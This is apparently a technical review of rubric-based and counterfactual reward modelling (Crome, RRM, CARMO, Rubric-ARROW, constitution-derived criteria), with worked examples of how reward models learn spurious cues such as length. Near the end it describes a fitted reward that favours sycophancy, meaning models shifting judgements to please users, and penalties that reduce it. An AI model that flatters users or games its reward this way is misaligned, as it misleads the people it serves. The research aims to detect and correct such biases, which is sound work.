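| Reward model | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
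| Ordinary reward model | 80.61% | 59.97% |
| Crome, Gemma-3-27B-IT as oracle | 85.15% | 67.90% |
| Crome, Gemini 2.0 Flash as oracle | 87.84% | 73.07% |

With the weaker oracle, the gain was 4.5 points instead of 7.2 on RewardBench, and about 60% as large on reWordBench. However, the oracle also writes the upgraded and degraded responses, so the difference between the last two rows could come from worse criteria or worse rewriting.

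A comparison of the lists themselves points towards rewriting. Srivastava and colleagues asked two other language models to count the attributes the oracles shared for 50 UltraFeedback questions. GPT-5.1 counted an average of 3.72 out of 5, and Gemini 3 Pro 3.52. These counts are somewhat too high. For a question about simulating genetic mutations in C#, the comparison reaches an overlap of five only by twice matching two of Gemma's attributes to a single Gemini attribute. In another case, it treats conciseness and clarity as the same thing. Allowing each attribute only one match lowers the average in the ten printed examples from 4.0 to 3.7.

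Even if the two oracles agreed closely, their criteria could be wrong, because both saw the same pair of answers and the same cue could mislead both. The limit that Ng and colleagues found for human labellers also applies here, because a bias that every judge shares looks just like a real criterion.

Crome's reward models also outperformed their oracles. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked 84.96% of the RewardBench pairs correctly when prompted directly, and Gemma ranked 82.96% correctly, about 2.9 and 2.2 points below the reward models trained on their output. Srivastava and colleagues take this as evidence that Crome does more than copy the oracle's preferences. However, the oracles ranked the responses without a rubric, so the comparison does not show how accurate they would have been if given their own criteria first.

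### Letting the judge read its own criteria

*CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) tested that arrangement with other models. In CARMO, a language model writes criteria for the prompt and then scores the responses against them. While writing the criteria, it can also see a reference answer or both responses.

Gupta and colleagues compared this with a baseline prompt and with a standard judging prompt that uses the same criteria for every task. Averaging their results over the four RewardBench categories gives these figures:

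| Judge | Baseline prompt | Fixed criteria | CARMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.2% | 86.1% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.9% | 84.6% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4 | 89.0% | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 90.7% | 92.2% |

Writing criteria for each prompt worked better than using fixed criteria for three of the four judges and made no real difference for GPT-4. Most of GPT-4o mini's gain came from difficult chat, where its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 85.7%. This result needs replication because the larger GPT-4o reached only 82.4% with the same method. Llama and GPT-4 did better on difficult chat with the baseline prompt than with CARMO.

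Accuracy was also higher in almost all parts of RewardBench when GPT-4o wrote the criteria once for each prompt and applied them to every response. When it wrote criteria and scored a response in a single call, the criteria could differ between two responses to the same prompt. Gupta and colleagues still list variation between runs and the number of tokens the method uses as limitations. To reduce the cost, they trained smaller models to imitate GPT-4's criteria and scores.

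Their paper also offers two theorems in favour of adaptive criteria. The first states that a linear model using only relevant features has a lower error than one that wastes some of its features on spurious ones. It assumes that CARMO's criteria are all relevant, which is the point in question. The second concerns any fixed set of criteria $c_1, \ldots, c_n$. It states that some true reward $R$ exists for which the best weighted sum of those criteria, with weights $w_1, \ldots, w_n$ and an added constant $b$, predicts no better than the average reward alone:

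$$\min_{b,\,w_1,\ldots,w_n} \mathbb{E}\left[\left(b + w_1 c_1 + \cdots + w_n c_n - R\right)^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(R)$$

This does not favour CARMO either, because its final score is also a single number for each prompt and response. One can therefore treat that score as a fixed criterion with $n = 1$ and construct a reward that it fails to predict. Gupta and colleagues present the theorems as insight into how other methods fail, and the evidence for CARMO comes from its test results.

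### Model-written and human-written rubrics compared

RubricBench measures the quality of model-written criteria more directly, because it changes the rubric but keeps the same judge. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many where the rejected answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, better formatted or more confident in tone. Ordinary reward models scored about 44% to 50%, no better than guessing. Systems that wrote their own rubric first reached about 58%, and human-written rubrics added about another 27 points.

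So the judges could apply good criteria but often failed to write them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that models check explicit instructions well but miss unstated ones, such as avoiding jargon when explaining blockchain to someone's grandparents. Extra computation kept helping when the judge used human rubrics, but brought diminishing gains when it used its own. The gap is probably smaller on everyday prompts, because the selection favoured complex instructions and cases where judge models had reasoned badly.

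*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) gives a different explanation for the same gap. It argues that models write descriptive criteria, which describe a good answer, when they need discriminative ones, which separate the better answer from the worse. With a method designed to produce discriminative criteria, the open model GPT-OSS-120B reached 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 83.1% with human rubrics.

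This seems to conflict with the rule that annotators should not see the responses, since looking for differences put the opening sentence on Crome's list. But a rubric that rewarded length or polish would do badly on RubricBench, where those cues often favour the wrong answer. The 82.8% result therefore suggests that criteria can distinguish between responses without relying on spurious cues, at least when a method tests them on more than the pair they came from.

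Models miss more detail when they write rubrics for specialised fields. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared generated rubrics with human-written ones for medical and research questions, and found that the generated rubrics captured the general intent but lacked the fine-grained, clinically grounded criteria. Adding a few example rubrics to the prompt helped modestly, while retrieving rubrics for similar questions or training directly on human-written rubrics helped more. However, these results measure similarity to the human text, and a differently worded rubric might rank answers just as well.

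*RUBAS* (2026) compared scores for AI agent safety instead. On 200 training examples, rubrics from GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5 gave broadly the same pattern of scores as a version revised by people, though the human version was generally stricter. GPT-5.1's weighted average error against that version was 0.115, close to the 0.120 by which its own rubrics varied over five runs. This is better agreement than RubricBench's results would suggest, but people made the reference rubrics by revising a draft, which leaves less room for disagreement than writing from scratch. Some systems train the rubric writer together with the judge.

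### Checking a criterion before training on it

A developer can test a proposed criterion by changing a response on that criterion alone and asking raters whether their judgement changes. The raters should see both versions in random order and should not know which criterion is under test. They also need to know enough about the subject to notice the change. One of Crome's degraded answers claims that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter", and a rater who knew no climate science might miss the error.

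To test whether the opening sentence matters in the global-warming example, the developer would first delete the reference to the missing table from the rejected answer, then show raters that answer with and without an introductory sentence. If the sentence made no difference, about 50 out of 100 independent judgements would favour each version, and chance would rarely push the count outside 40 to 60. A count of 53 would give no reason to keep the criterion, while 75 would show that raters care about the sentence. Their preference might only be a matter of taste, so the developer should also ask them for their reasons.

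Reber and colleagues found that when a language model rewrites a response, it also corrects typos. If a language model makes the edit, the test therefore needs a different baseline from the original response. The developer can ask the same model to rewrite the original without changing the criterion, then compare the two rewrites, so that both include any incidental improvements.

Testing all 25 elements for every prompt would take more work than writing the rubrics by hand. But the same attributes recur across many prompts, so a developer can test each common one on a sample of prompts from each type of task. If raters reward conciseness in factual answers but ignore it in stories, the oracle's instructions can include it only for the factual answers.

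## Building training pairs that change one criterion at a time

A rubric-trained reward model does not receive its rubric as input, so the criteria can influence it only through the training pairs. Crome adds two kinds of pair to the original preference data. Some contain a response and a rewrite that differs from it on one criterion, with the better one labeled. The others are tie pairs, labeled to show that neither response is better, which train the model to ignore the differences between them. Crome's tie pairs closely resemble those of an earlier method, RRM, which uses no criteria.

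### RRM's borrowed answers

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that both responses in an ordinary preference pair nearly always address the prompt. A reward model can therefore do well by relying on features such as length or bold text, without using the prompt. They call these features context-free artifacts because they depend only on the responses. The contextual signal is how well a response meets the need in the prompt. If the artifacts and this signal are perfectly correlated, no amount of ordinary data can show which one determines the label.

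RRM breaks the correlation by borrowing. It shuffles the data twice, so that each prompt comes with its own two responses and four more from two other prompts. Six responses form 15 pairs. One of these is the original pair, and RRM labels the other 14 by rule:

- If one response belongs to the prompt and the other is borrowed, the prompt's own response wins (8 pairs).
- If both are borrowed, the pair is a tie (6 pairs).

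Suppose the preferred response is longer in 80% of the original pairs. In the eight pairs with one borrowed response, the winner is longer half the time, because all the responses come from the same pool. Picking the longer response is then correct for $(0.8 + 8 \times 0.5)/9$, or 53%, of the nine pairs that have a winner.

A model that first checks which response fits the prompt, and uses length only when both do, is still right $(0.8 + 8)/9$, or 98%, of the time. It can also call every pair of borrowed responses a tie. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that their extra pairs remove the influence of artifacts on the label, but they define an artifact as depending only on the responses. A preference for length that applies only when both responses are relevant also depends on the prompt, so the proof does not cover it.

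The labelling rule also assumes that even a rejected response is acceptable for its own prompt, since a language model usually wrote it for that prompt. This assumption can fail when the right response is a refusal. If a user asks how to plan a kidnapping and the rejected response gives instructions, RRM would label those instructions better than a "Sorry, I can't help with that" taken from another prompt, although the refusal is the better reply.

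Despite these weaknesses, the method works reasonably well. Liu and colleagues report that it raised a pairwise model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%, and *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that it is effective. Srivastava and colleagues mainly object that it is coarse. Comparing an answer about colds with a bread recipe teaches a reward model to recognise relevance, but does little to teach it which of two relevant answers is more accurate.

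### Upgraded and degraded responses

Crome's rewrites are meant to supply that finer comparison. The oracle model uses its five attributes and their elements to improve the rejected response on one attribute at a time, and it degrades the chosen response in the same way. This produces ten rewrites for each of the roughly 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, or about 600,000 in all.

To upgrade a response, the oracle receives the question, the response, the name of one attribute and the elements for that attribute. It is instructed to identify which elements the response contains, change them to improve the attribute significantly, and leave the other attributes intact. It must then reread the result and revise it if necessary. The prompt for a degradation is nearly identical, except that the oracle is instructed to distort the elements. Srivastava and colleagues print this prompt for non-safety questions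 but no counterpart for safety questions, which makes it harder to reproduce Crome's large gain on safety questions.

Each rewrite that passes verification forms a pair with its original. An upgraded response is labeled better than the rejected response it came from, and a chosen response is labeled better than its degraded version. For the question about antibiotics and colds, an upgrade in completeness might add that antibiotics act on bacteria, and the reward model would learn to score that version higher.

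Crome upgrades only rejected responses and degrades only chosen ones. This may matter, because Reber and colleagues point out that adding an attribute to responses that lack it can have a very different effect on a reward model's score from removing it from responses that have it. Crome's data also contain no improved versions of chosen responses, although a reward model has to recognise such improvements when a policy becomes better than the models that wrote the training data.

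### Edits that leak into other criteria

We can attribute a rewrite's label to one criterion only if the rewrite changes nothing else important. The request for a table of two causes of global warming shows how hard this is, even when the verifier passes the rewrite.

To make the chosen answer less clear, the oracle deleted the sentence explaining that greenhouse gases trap heat and the example about cleared forests. The remaining text is still perfectly clear but less complete, and the text in the description column shrank from 80 words to 45. The pair is labeled as a difference in clarity, but it trains the reward model to prefer the longer, more complete answer.

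The accuracy upgrade leaks in the opposite direction. The oracle had little to correct in the rejected answer's descriptions, so it added material about the greenhouse effect, dark surfaces and evaporation, and the descriptions grew from 49 words to 87. The completeness and clarity upgrades also added an identical sentence about gases trapping heat, and both mentioned that deforestation reduces the absorption of carbon dioxide. Upgrading three different attributes thus produced much the same lesson. All five upgrades also removed the rejected answer's reference to a nonexistent table.

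Padding can also introduce mistakes. To make the chosen answer less concise, the oracle added that once trees are gone, sunlight "is reflected back, causing warming". This contradicts the previous sentence, in which warming occurs because the land reflects less sunlight. The padded answer still passed verification as a change in conciseness alone.

The cleanest edit is the degradation in format, which turns the table into running text and keeps the wording of every description.

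For this prompt, the edits mostly reinforce length as a cue. The better response is also longer in eight of the nine pairs that passed verification, although in the format degradation pair it is longer by only the three words of the table's header. The exception is the padded answer. The shortened answer would have been a second exception, but it failed verification. One prompt cannot show how common this pattern is across 60,000 prompts, but the earlier regression example had the same problem, because its data could not separate completeness from length.

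A habit such as fixing typos, which Reber and colleagues noticed in GPT-4o, does less harm than a change in length. In Crome, the rewrite is the winner in an upgrade and the loser in a degradation. If the oracle tidies the text both times, the tidier text wins in only half of the pairs, so favouring tidiness does not help the reward model predict the winner overall. Changes in length do not cancel out, because they tend to go in opposite directions in upgrades and degradations.

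Reber and colleagues correct their measurements by comparing pairs of rewrites. Training on such pairs would put both versions in the oracle's style, but it would require a second rewrite for every pair and would still not correct for length.

### Three ways to make a tie pair

Tie pairs are Crome's answer to cues that change along with a criterion, and Srivastava and colleagues tried three kinds.

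Crome uses irrelevant-query pairs. Each pair takes two answers to the same question, either from the original data or from the rewrites, and attaches them to an unrelated question. In one example, the two answers describe the themes of *The Chances*, a play by John Fletcher, and the new question is about the difference between RS232 and RS485, two standards for connecting electronic equipment. Neither answer helps with the new question, so the pair is labeled a tie. This step involves no rewriting, so it cannot introduce new leaks. If an earlier upgrade made an answer longer as well as more accurate, the tie pair contains both differences, and the reward model must ignore both for that question.

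Content-aligned pairs keep the original question. The oracle compares the chosen and rejected responses attribute by attribute, with instructions to consider only content, not presentation. Given a second prompt, it then rewrites the rejected response to match the chosen one in content while keeping the rejected response's structure. If this succeeds, the rewrite and the chosen response are equally good and differ only in presentation, which justifies labeling them a tie. The same procedure can repair a degraded response and pair it with the original.

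The alignment is only approximate, as Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge, and some spurious attributes change with the content. In the global-warming example, giving the shorter rejected answer all the chosen answer's content would also make it about as long. A tie between the two would then teach the reward model nothing about length. The method is more informative when the rejected answer is long because of padding, since some of the padding may remain after the rewrite.

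Paraphrase pairs consist of a response and a reworded version of it. Srivastava and colleagues object that rewording may accidentally change the meaning and does not produce the kinds of variation found in real responses. Their own prompt probably adds to the second problem, because it asks the oracle to paraphrase "while maintaining the style", even though these pairs are supposed to vary style.

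### Filtering the pairs

The rewrites and the irrelevant-query pairs each add ten times the original amount of data, bringing the total to 21 times the original, or about 1.26 million pairs. Srivastava and colleagues then discard most of the new pairs with a filter they credit to RRM.

The filter uses a baseline reward model trained only on the original pairs. For responses $A$ and $B$, let $p$ be the baseline's probability that $B$ is better, and let $t$ be the value the label calls for: 1 if $B$ is better, 0 if $A$ is better and 0.5 for a tie. The pair stays in the data only if

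$$|p - t| > 0.2$$

Suppose $B$ is an upgrade in accuracy, so that $t = 1$, and the baseline gives it a 90% chance of being better. The difference is $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, and the filter drops the pair because the baseline's prediction is already close to the label. If the label is a tie and the baseline gives one response an 85% chance, the difference is $0.85 - 0.5 = 0.35$, so the pair stays. The filter keeps preference pairs when the baseline gives the labelled winner less than an 80% chance, and tie pairs when it gives either response more than a 70% chance.

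After verification and filtering, the data set is about 3.5 times its original size. Since it still includes all the original pairs, about 150,000 of the 1.2 million new pairs were kept, or one in eight.

The filter probably reduces leakage. If the baseline has learned to favour length, it will usually be confident about an upgrade that is both more accurate and longer, and the filter will remove that pair. The baseline will be less confident about a chosen answer and its padded version, so that pair will tend to stay. The surviving pairs should include a larger share in which the longer response is the wrong one. Counting how often the better response is longer, before and after filtering, would measure this effect.

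However, the filter concentrates labelling errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs have the wrong label, and the baseline confidently picks the truly better response 90% of the time. The filter keeps 95 of the 950 correctly labelled pairs. It also keeps at least 45 of the 50 mislabelled pairs, because the baseline disagrees with their labels. The share of wrong labels rises from 5% to about a third. Verification comes before the filter and should catch many of these errors, but the global-warming example shows that verification passes some doubtful rewrites.

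### What the extra data cost

Srivastava and colleagues compare the $120 cost of generating the rewrites with the $300 cost of training RRM, which took 15 hours on eight A100 processors at a total of $20 an hour. The $120 corresponds to 500 output tokens per rewrite, though the prompts also ask the oracle to write out its reasoning before each one. The criteria and the verification add to the cost of the data, but the total is probably still comparable to the cost of a training run.

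The Crome paper tests whether RRM would catch up to Crome if it had the same budget by giving RRM 25% and 50% more data. It also reports training Crome on less data.

| Training data | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| RRM, about 230,000 examples | 82.53% | 63.92% |
| RRM, 25% more | 82.76% | 64.54% |
| RRM, 50% more | 82.55% | 64.53% |
| Crome, about 230,000 examples | 87.93% | 73.07% |
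| Crome, a fifth fewer | 85.81% | 73.51% |
| Crome, a third fewer | 85.95% | 73.66% |

More data of the same kind hardly helped RRM. With the smaller sets, Crome's score fell about two points on RewardBench and did not fall on reWordBench, so its advantage does not depend on the amount of data or money spent.

The comparison doesn't show where Crome's advantage comes from. The extra money went to text and judgements from Gemini 2.0 Flash for Crome, and to more ordinary preference pairs for RRM. A stricter control would be to spend the $120 on the same model without giving it any criteria, for example by asking it only to improve or worsen each response. If that worked as well, changing one criterion at a time would not explain Crome's advantage.

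### The loss

Crome trains on the original pairs, the surviving rewrites and the surviving tie pairs together. For pairs with a winner, it uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. For tie pairs, Srivastava and colleagues add a second term with a weight $\lambda$, which they set to 1. Writing $\Delta_{wl}$ for the winner's score minus the loser's, $\Delta_{12}$ for the score gap in a tie pair, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the loss should be

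$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \ln \sigma(\Delta_{wl}) \; - \; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{ties}} \left[\ln \sigma(\Delta_{12}) + \ln \sigma(-\Delta_{12})\right]$$

The tie term is the average of the losses the model would incur if the first response won and if the second won. With equal scores, each outcome has a probability of one half, and the loss is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$. With a gap of 2, the model gives one response an 88.1% chance and the other 11.9%, and the loss is

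$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ln 0.881 + \ln 0.119\right) = 1.127$$

The loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, so training moves them closer together. It never reaches zero, because a model that gives equal scores still assigns each outcome only a 50% chance.

The formula in the paper has one minus sign too many in front of the tie term. As printed, a gap of 0 would contribute $-0.693$ and a gap of 2 would contribute $-1.127$. Because training minimises the loss, it would favour ever larger gaps. The mistake appears in both the June 2025 and ICLR versions. It is almost certainly a misprint and not an error in the code, since the surrounding text says the term encourages a gap near zero.

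### What an irrelevant question can teach

The case for irrelevant-query pairs is that a model that learns to ignore length on unrelated questions will also ignore it on relevant ones. This does not follow. Consider a reward model that scores responses as

$$R = r \times (\text{accuracy} + 0.5 \times \text{length})$$

where $r$ is 1 if the response is relevant to the prompt and 0 if it is not, accuracy runs from 0 to 10, and length is in hundreds of words. Suppose one answer about *The Chances* has an accuracy of 6 and is 400 words long, while another has an accuracy of 7 and is 100 words long. For the question about the play, the first scores $6 + 2 = 8$ and the second scores $7 + 0.5 = 7.5$, so the less accurate answer wins because it is longer. For the question about RS232, both score 0. The tie loss is 0.693, the lowest possible value, and the same is true of every other irrelevant-query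 pair. Training on more of them would leave the preference for length unchanged.

Srivastava and colleagues nearly concede this in their appendix, where they explain that if a reward model has wrongly learned to reward bullet points, the tie labels teach it to reward them only when the answer is relevant. The formula above describes a model that treats length the same way.

The pairs penalise a model that rewards length regardless of the question. If the score were $r \times \text{accuracy} + 0.5 \times \text{length}$, the two answers would score 2 and 0.5 on the question about RS232, and the tie loss would penalise the gap. But training could close this gap either by removing the reward for length or by limiting it to relevant answers. The original preference pairs favour the second outcome, because length still helps to predict their labels.

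Content-aligned ties avoid this problem because the question stays relevant. Suppose the oracle rewrites both answers to an accuracy of 7 but leaves their lengths at 400 and 100 words. With the first formula they score 9 and 7.5, a gap of 1.5, and the tie loss is 0.951. The loss falls to 0.693 only if length gets no weight. This method requires the oracle to equalize accuracy while preserving the difference in length, and the global-warming example suggests it cannot always do so.

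### How the tie pairs compared in practice

Srivastava and colleagues trained pairwise models with each kind of tie pair, with an equal mixture of two kinds, and with no tie pairs. The table gives the gains over RRM in percentage points.

| Added to the upgrades and degradations | RewardBench | Difficult chat only | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tie pairs | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| Irrelevant-query pairs | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
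| Paraphrase pairs | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| Content-aligned pairs | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
| Irrelevant-query and content-aligned pairs | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

Irrelevant-query pairs did best on RewardBench and content-aligned pairs did best on reWordBench, roughly as the argument above predicts. Content-aligned ties teach a model to ignore differences in presentation between relevant answers, and they added 3.3 points on reWordBench's edited responses.

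Irrelevant-query pairs did not improve results on reWordBench. The score was 1.1 points lower than with no tie pairs, but that difference is too small to count against them, because the paper's figures for the same model's lead over RRM also differ by a point (8.1 versus 9.1 in the main comparison). The paper's text claims that every kind of tie pair beat training without them. These figures contradict that on both benchmarks, although the shortfalls on RewardBench are only 0.1 and 0.2 points.

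Irrelevant-query pairs get nearly all of their advantage on RewardBench from difficult chat. They raised the score there by 7.7 points compared with no tie pairs, which adds 1.9 points to the four-category average, the same as their whole lead. RRM, which also trains on borrowed answers, is strong in this category too, at 71% against 64% for an ordinary reward model. Both methods make the model check whether an answer fits its question, so irrelevant-query pairs may help mainly by teaching relevance, and only a little by teaching the model to ignore spurious cues.

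Crome achieved most of its gain on reWordBench without tie pairs. Upgrades and degradations alone added 9.2 points despite their leaks, perhaps because the filter removes many of the pairs in which a cue and the label agree.

Using irrelevant-query pairs for the final model thus favoured RewardBench performance over robustness. The June 2025 version reports in its main text that content-aligned pairs did best on reWordBench, while the ICLR version shows that result only in an appendix chart. For a developer mainly concerned with spurious cues, the equal mixture looks like the better choice, since it scores 0.8 points lower on RewardBench but 3.2 points higher on reWordBench. However, it requires the oracle to compare and rewrite responses for half of the tie pairs, whereas irrelevant-query pairs take almost no effort to make.

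## Training a reward model that reads the rubric

A rubric-conditioned reward model receives a list of criteria each time it scores a response, so training has to teach it to apply any list, including lists unlike those in its training data.

### What the model reads and returns

Most rubric-conditioned reward models are language models that write out their judgement. *R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form. The model reads a task description, the user's request, one or more responses, and a rubric. It then writes an explanation followed by a verdict, which can be a grade from 1 to 5, a choice between two responses, or "true" or "false". *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a "principle", a short statement of what to reward, instead of an itemised list. Its model reads the principle, a prompt and several responses, and writes its reasoning, a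 score for each response and a ranking.

Both models apply the whole rubric at once, so the user sees an overall verdict with an explanation. Other designs return a verdict on each criterion. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge model that reads one response and a numbered list of criteria, then writes an explanation and "true" or "false" for each criterion. The model produces all the verdicts in a single pass, so its explanation for the first criterion is part of its input when it judges the second, and a good first impression can influence later verdicts.

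*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by grading each criterion in a separate call, with worked examples for that criterion. But it uses 89 criteria, and one of its three models had to produce about 2.35 million grades.

The rubric can come from a user, a developer or another model. According to Yu and colleagues, DeepSeek's generalist reward model writes several principles for a prompt and selects the best one when it scores. They object that this does not fully account for people who would rank the same responses differently. Rubric-ARROW also writes its criteria, using a separate model called the rubric generator.

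### From verdicts to a score

Rubric-ARROW gives a weight of 3 to each requirement the user stated explicitly and a weight of 1 to each general standard, such as clarity. The simplest score is the total weight of the criteria marked "true" divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

Suppose a user asks why antibiotics do not cure a cold and wants an explanation in under 100 words. Answer A is short enough and accurate but hard to follow. Answer B is short enough and clear but inaccurate. Both score $(3+1)/5 = 0.8$, so the reward model cannot rank one above the other.

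Jiang and colleagues break such ties with the judge's probabilities. They replace each 1 or 0 with the probability the judge assigns to "true" minus the probability it assigns to "false" when it writes its verdict. If those probabilities are 95% and 5%, the margin is 0.90.

| Criterion | Weight | Margin for A | Margin for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 words | 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accurate | 1 | 0.80 | −0.70 |
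| Clear | 1 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Weighted score | | 0.66 | 0.52 |

True-or-false verdicts left 29% of the pairs tied on InfoBench and 26% on IFBench, two tests of instruction-following. Using probabilities instead raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 64% to 84% on InfoBench and from 57% to 71% on IFBench.

But any method of breaking ties would produce part of that gain. Tossing a coin for each tie would give about 78% and 70%, so on IFBench the probabilities were hardly better than a coin toss. Because random probabilities did much worse, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the judge's confidence is meaningful. But their control used random numbers for every pair, including those the judge had already ranked correctly.

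### Training the generator and the judge in turn

Rubric-ARROW's generator and judge both start from Qwen3-8B, an open language model. They first learn by imitation from rubrics written for OpenRubrics and from verdicts by GPT-5-mini. Jiang and colleagues keep only examples in which GPT-5-mini scored the preferred response higher. The two models then take turns for three rounds, one learning by reinforcement while the other stays fixed. This stage uses ordinary preference pairs and no further labels from a stronger model.

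The instructions forbid the generator from including topic-specific content. The generator may ask for an accurate explanation, but it may not write "states that antibiotics act on bacteria", as in the earlier sample rubric, so the judge has to supply the medical knowledge.

In its turn, the judge scores each response several times, and each score earns a reward of 1 if it is on the correct side of the other response's average. Suppose the preferred response gets 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 (average 0.5), and the rejected one gets 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 (average 0.4). Two of the preferred response's scores are above 0.4, and two of the rejected response's scores are below 0.5, so four of the six scores earn the reward.

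Comparing with an average makes the training signal less noisy. If the scores vary normally with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the preferred response's true mean is higher by $\Delta$, the chance that a comparison favours the preferred response is

$$J_n = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $n$ is the number of scores per response. When $\Delta = \sigma$, the chance is 76% with one score each and 82% with six. Another theorem in the paper shows that $J_n$ exceeds one half only if the preferred response has the higher mean. Both results concern agreement with the recorded preference, whatever the reason for that preference.

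In the generator's turn, it writes several rubrics for a prompt, and the fixed judge uses each one to score both responses. A rubric recovers the human preference if the preferred response gets the higher score. Its reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1.1 & \text{if it recovers the preference, is the shortest that does, and } \bar K \ge 5 \\ 1 & \text{if it recovers the preference otherwise} \\ -1 & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

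where $\bar K$ is the average number of criteria in the successful rubrics. If four of six rubrics succeed, with 4, 5, 6 and 7 criteria, the average is 5.5. The shortest earns 1.1, the other three earn 1, and the two failures earn −1. If the successful rubrics had 3, 4, 5 and 6 criteria, the average would be 4.5 and none would earn the bonus. The minimum average is there to stop the generator from drifting towards rubrics that are too short.

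The reinforcement algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which makes outputs more probable if they receive higher rewards than others for the same input. When every rubric for a pair succeeds, their rewards differ only in the brevity bonus, so the generator learns only to write shorter rubrics.

### Rubric-ARROW's results

Jiang and colleagues report average accuracy over ten benchmark scores, most of them for chat and instruction-following. The last column gives the result of a majority vote over five runs.

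| Model | Single run | Five-run vote |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to write and apply rubrics | 57.3% | not reported |
| Rubric-ARROW, warm-up only | 69.3% | 72.0% |
| Rubric-RM, from OpenRubrics | 70.1% | 73.0% |
| RIFL, another trained rubric system | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Rubric-ARROW | 73.1% | 75.6% |

The warm-up, which used rubrics and verdicts from outside the alternating stage, accounts for 12.0 points of the gain over prompting, and the alternating stage adds 3.8. The paper reports a 3.0-point advantage over Rubric-RM, but RIFL was the stronger competing model in single runs and trailed Rubric-ARROW by only 1.4 points. Without the bonus for short rubrics, Rubric-ARROW's average was 72.3%.

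In best-of-N sampling on 100 prompts, Rubric-ARROW's choices stayed close in quality to the best available response, while those of Rubric-RM and an ordinary reward model began to get worse after N = 8. A strong language model scored the responses using the benchmark's own rubric. A policy trained by DPO on Rubric-ARROW's preferences reached 80.7% on IFEval, which tests whether a response follows explicit instructions, compared with 79.5% with Rubric-RM's preferences and 77.3% before training.

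One printed example, a prompt asking for the difference between birding and bird watching, shows how much the result depends on the judge. The correct answer says birding is more active and committed, while the wrong answer says people do birding with their eyes and bird watching with their ears. RIFL's rubric of eight criteria, including conciseness, organisation and neutral tone, favours the wrong answer. With Rubric-ARROW's weights, the wrong answer would get 0.6 and the correct one 0.4.

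Jiang and colleagues attribute the wrong ranking to the surface-level criteria, but the judge also marked the correct answer, a single plain sentence, as not concise, not neutral and not accurate. With those three verdicts corrected, the same rubric would have favoured the correct answer by 0.7 to 0.6. Rubric-ARROW's three criteria produced the correct ranking, though its judge still marked the correct answer as failing to address the main differences, "such as activity level".

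### Fitting weights to a constitution

Rubric-ARROW fixes its weights in advance, whereas Gaebler and colleagues estimate theirs from preferences, using the same criteria for every prompt. A language model derived 329 criteria from Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how its model Claude should behave. The researchers kept the 89 that varied enough in their tests or that they needed for their experiments.

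They repeated the procedure with three open models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model graded a pool of responses on every criterion. It then read the full constitution and ranked the same responses from best to worst. The reward is a weighted sum of the grades,

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{89} \beta_k\, \phi_k(x,y)$$

where $\phi_k$ is the grade on criterion $k$ and $\beta_k$ is its weight. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings, connects the weights to the rankings. It makes the probability that a response takes first place proportional to $e^{r}$, then repeats the calculation for second place among the responses that remain. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first response has a 67% chance of coming first, and the second then has a 73% chance of beating the third. The fitting procedure chooses the weights that make the observed rankings most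 probable.

Sycophancy here means changing a judgement to suit the user. It is hard to grade from one response because praise may be deserved. The grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a second response from the same model, and grades how far the original differs from the second in the direction the user wants.

Claude's constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The reward model fitted to Gemma's rankings would therefore score a more sycophantic response higher if all other grades were equal. This incentive is visible here as a single number, whereas an ordinary reward model could have learned it without anyone noticing.

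Gemma's rankings may not have favoured sycophancy overall, despite the positive sign. Each fitted weight describes the effect of one criterion with the other 88 held fixed. Some of the criteria overlap, and the 89 weights were estimated from only 800 rankings, so a correlated criterion could have changed the sign.

Gaebler and colleagues then refitted the model so that desirable behaviours could not have negative weights and undesirable ones could not have positive weights. They left two criteria about political argument unconstrained. This rules out a reward for sycophancy, but the results were otherwise "qualitatively similar" to those of the original fit. The constraint also allows a weight of zero, which would neither reward nor penalise sycophancy.

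The measured fall in sycophancy came from an explicit penalty. The researchers subtracted points for sycophancy and for "performative independence", which means shifting a judgement away from what the user wants. They used the modified reward to select responses for further training. As the penalty increased, the trained models' ratings of a text depended less on whether the user had claimed to like it, even for types of text not used in training. Some dependence remained at high penalties, which the researchers attribute partly to grading errors.

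They also tested whether a limited set of criteria can keep a bias out. In a task of choosing between two jobs for a person, they altered the preference labels to favour gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models reproduced the bias, while those trained with the rubric-based reward changed little, with or without the sign constraints. The rubric has a criterion for treating people differently by gender, but none for which gender gets which job, so the weights cannot directly express the stereotype.

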